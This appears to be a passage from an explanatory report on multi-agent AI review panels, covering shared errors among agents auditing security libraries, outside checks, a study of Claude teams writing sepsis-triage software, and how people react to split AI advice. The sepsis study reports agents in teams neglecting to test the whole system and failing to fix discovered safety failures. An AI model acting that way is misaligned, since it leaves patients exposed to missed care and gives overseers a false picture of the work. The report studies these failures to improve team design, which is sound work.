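Agarwal's April 2026 study has a clearer example of a fresh reviewer catching a shared error. Three agents examining wolfSSL, another security library, read the same specification and misunderstood the byte order in the same way. A reviewer that started without their context found the mistake. But the reviewer was also a stronger model from the same family, so its fresh context may not be why it succeeded.

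Agarwal uses this example and the lcms2 flaw to argue that unanimity can be a warning sign, whether agents all accept a finding or all reject it. The argument explicitly rests on these two cases, which show that both kinds of mistake happen, but not how often they happen or whether fresh reviewers usually catch them.

### Checks outside the panel

An outside check can expose a misconception that every agent shares. Ten of Agarwal's reviewers unanimously confirmed a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They believed an attacker could learn about encrypted messages by sending altered ones and comparing the program's responses. They all assumed that a message with valid padding (extra data in a fixed format) would always give the program the real key.

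More than 80 agents had supported a false finding before another agent disproved it by compiling OpenSSL and running three tests. Both tests with a wrong key returned the same value, so the responses would not have helped an attacker.

Outside checks can also save computation. In Agarwal's standard procedure, three agents argue over each suspected defect, and five more argue over each one that survives. A test that uses less computation than eight agents would be worth running first, though some defects are hard to reproduce.

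A test can give a wrong result if the agents build their own mistake into it. One of Agarwal's test programs for wolfSSL appeared to find a secret value leaking from the library, but the program had calculated that value itself. A test needs to measure something that doesn't depend on the agents' assumptions. When there is no code to run, as with a hospital prescription, ordinary software can recalculate the dose and check the drug against a database of known interactions.

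### Naming a safety lead

A team can miss a problem because no agent looks for it, even if none of them is conforming. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of nine copies of a Claude model, with one as project manager and eight as programmers. The teams had to write software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was meant to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no solution could do both.

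Teams generally caught fewer cases than a single copy working alone. The difference was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 35 to 36 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 1 to 5 points for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. Agents in teams tended to stick to their own part of the program. They were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program or discover that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they discovered it. In a statistical analysis, these behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the difference. The researchers attribute the difference to diffusion of responsibility.

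Mutual critique did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview but was unreliable overall. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked for three of the five models and had uneven results for the other two. The most reliable approach combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, which brought all five models back to about the level of a single agent.

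The same combination worked best on a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. It brought four of the models to within a few points of a single agent, but Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind.

Appointing a safety lead makes one agent responsible for testing the whole system and gives it the authority to act on what it finds, though it doesn't remove a misconception the agents share. A drug panel could similarly make one copy responsible for checking every prescription against the patient's other medicines.

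The safety scores also reflect a value judgment. A team that misses more sepsis cases usually spends less, and the researchers treat the single agent's balance between catching sepsis and limiting spending as the target. The danger of missing fatal cases is a strong reason to prefer that balance, but the scores don't measure accuracy the way a mathematics test does. The study also tested only Claude models, so other models may respond differently to a safety lead.

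### How people respond to a split panel

Dissent can stop people from trusting a panel too much, but it can also make them reject good advice. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran two experiments with 348 people in total. In the first, 260 people predicted strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether people would want a second date. Participants made an initial prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AI models, and then made a final prediction. The models were simple decision trees with 70 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o wrote explanations of their answers.

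The table covers panels of three models and cases where a person initially disagreed with the panel's majority.

| Task | Person right, majority wrong: kept own answer (3–0 / 2–1) | Person wrong, majority right: switched (3–0 / 2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% / 60% | 90% / 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% / 75% | 54% / 31% |
| Dating | 32% / 65% | 59% / 37% |

One dissenting model made people much more likely to keep a correct answer, but much less likely to correct a wrong one. Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off when they told language models to be more independent.

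Advice from five models improved people's accuracy on all three tasks when the models split 4–1, but made no significant difference when they split 3–2. Some participants said disagreement between the models confused them, but confusion may not be the only reason, since a 3–2 vote also contains less information than a 4–1 vote. People made more accurate predictions with three models than with one on the income and dating tasks, but five models brought no further gain.

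A doctor who sees only "5 out of 8" has little basis for deciding whether to follow the majority. If one of the three dissenting copies has found a blood test that rules out option B, the screen should show the doctor that result along with the vote.
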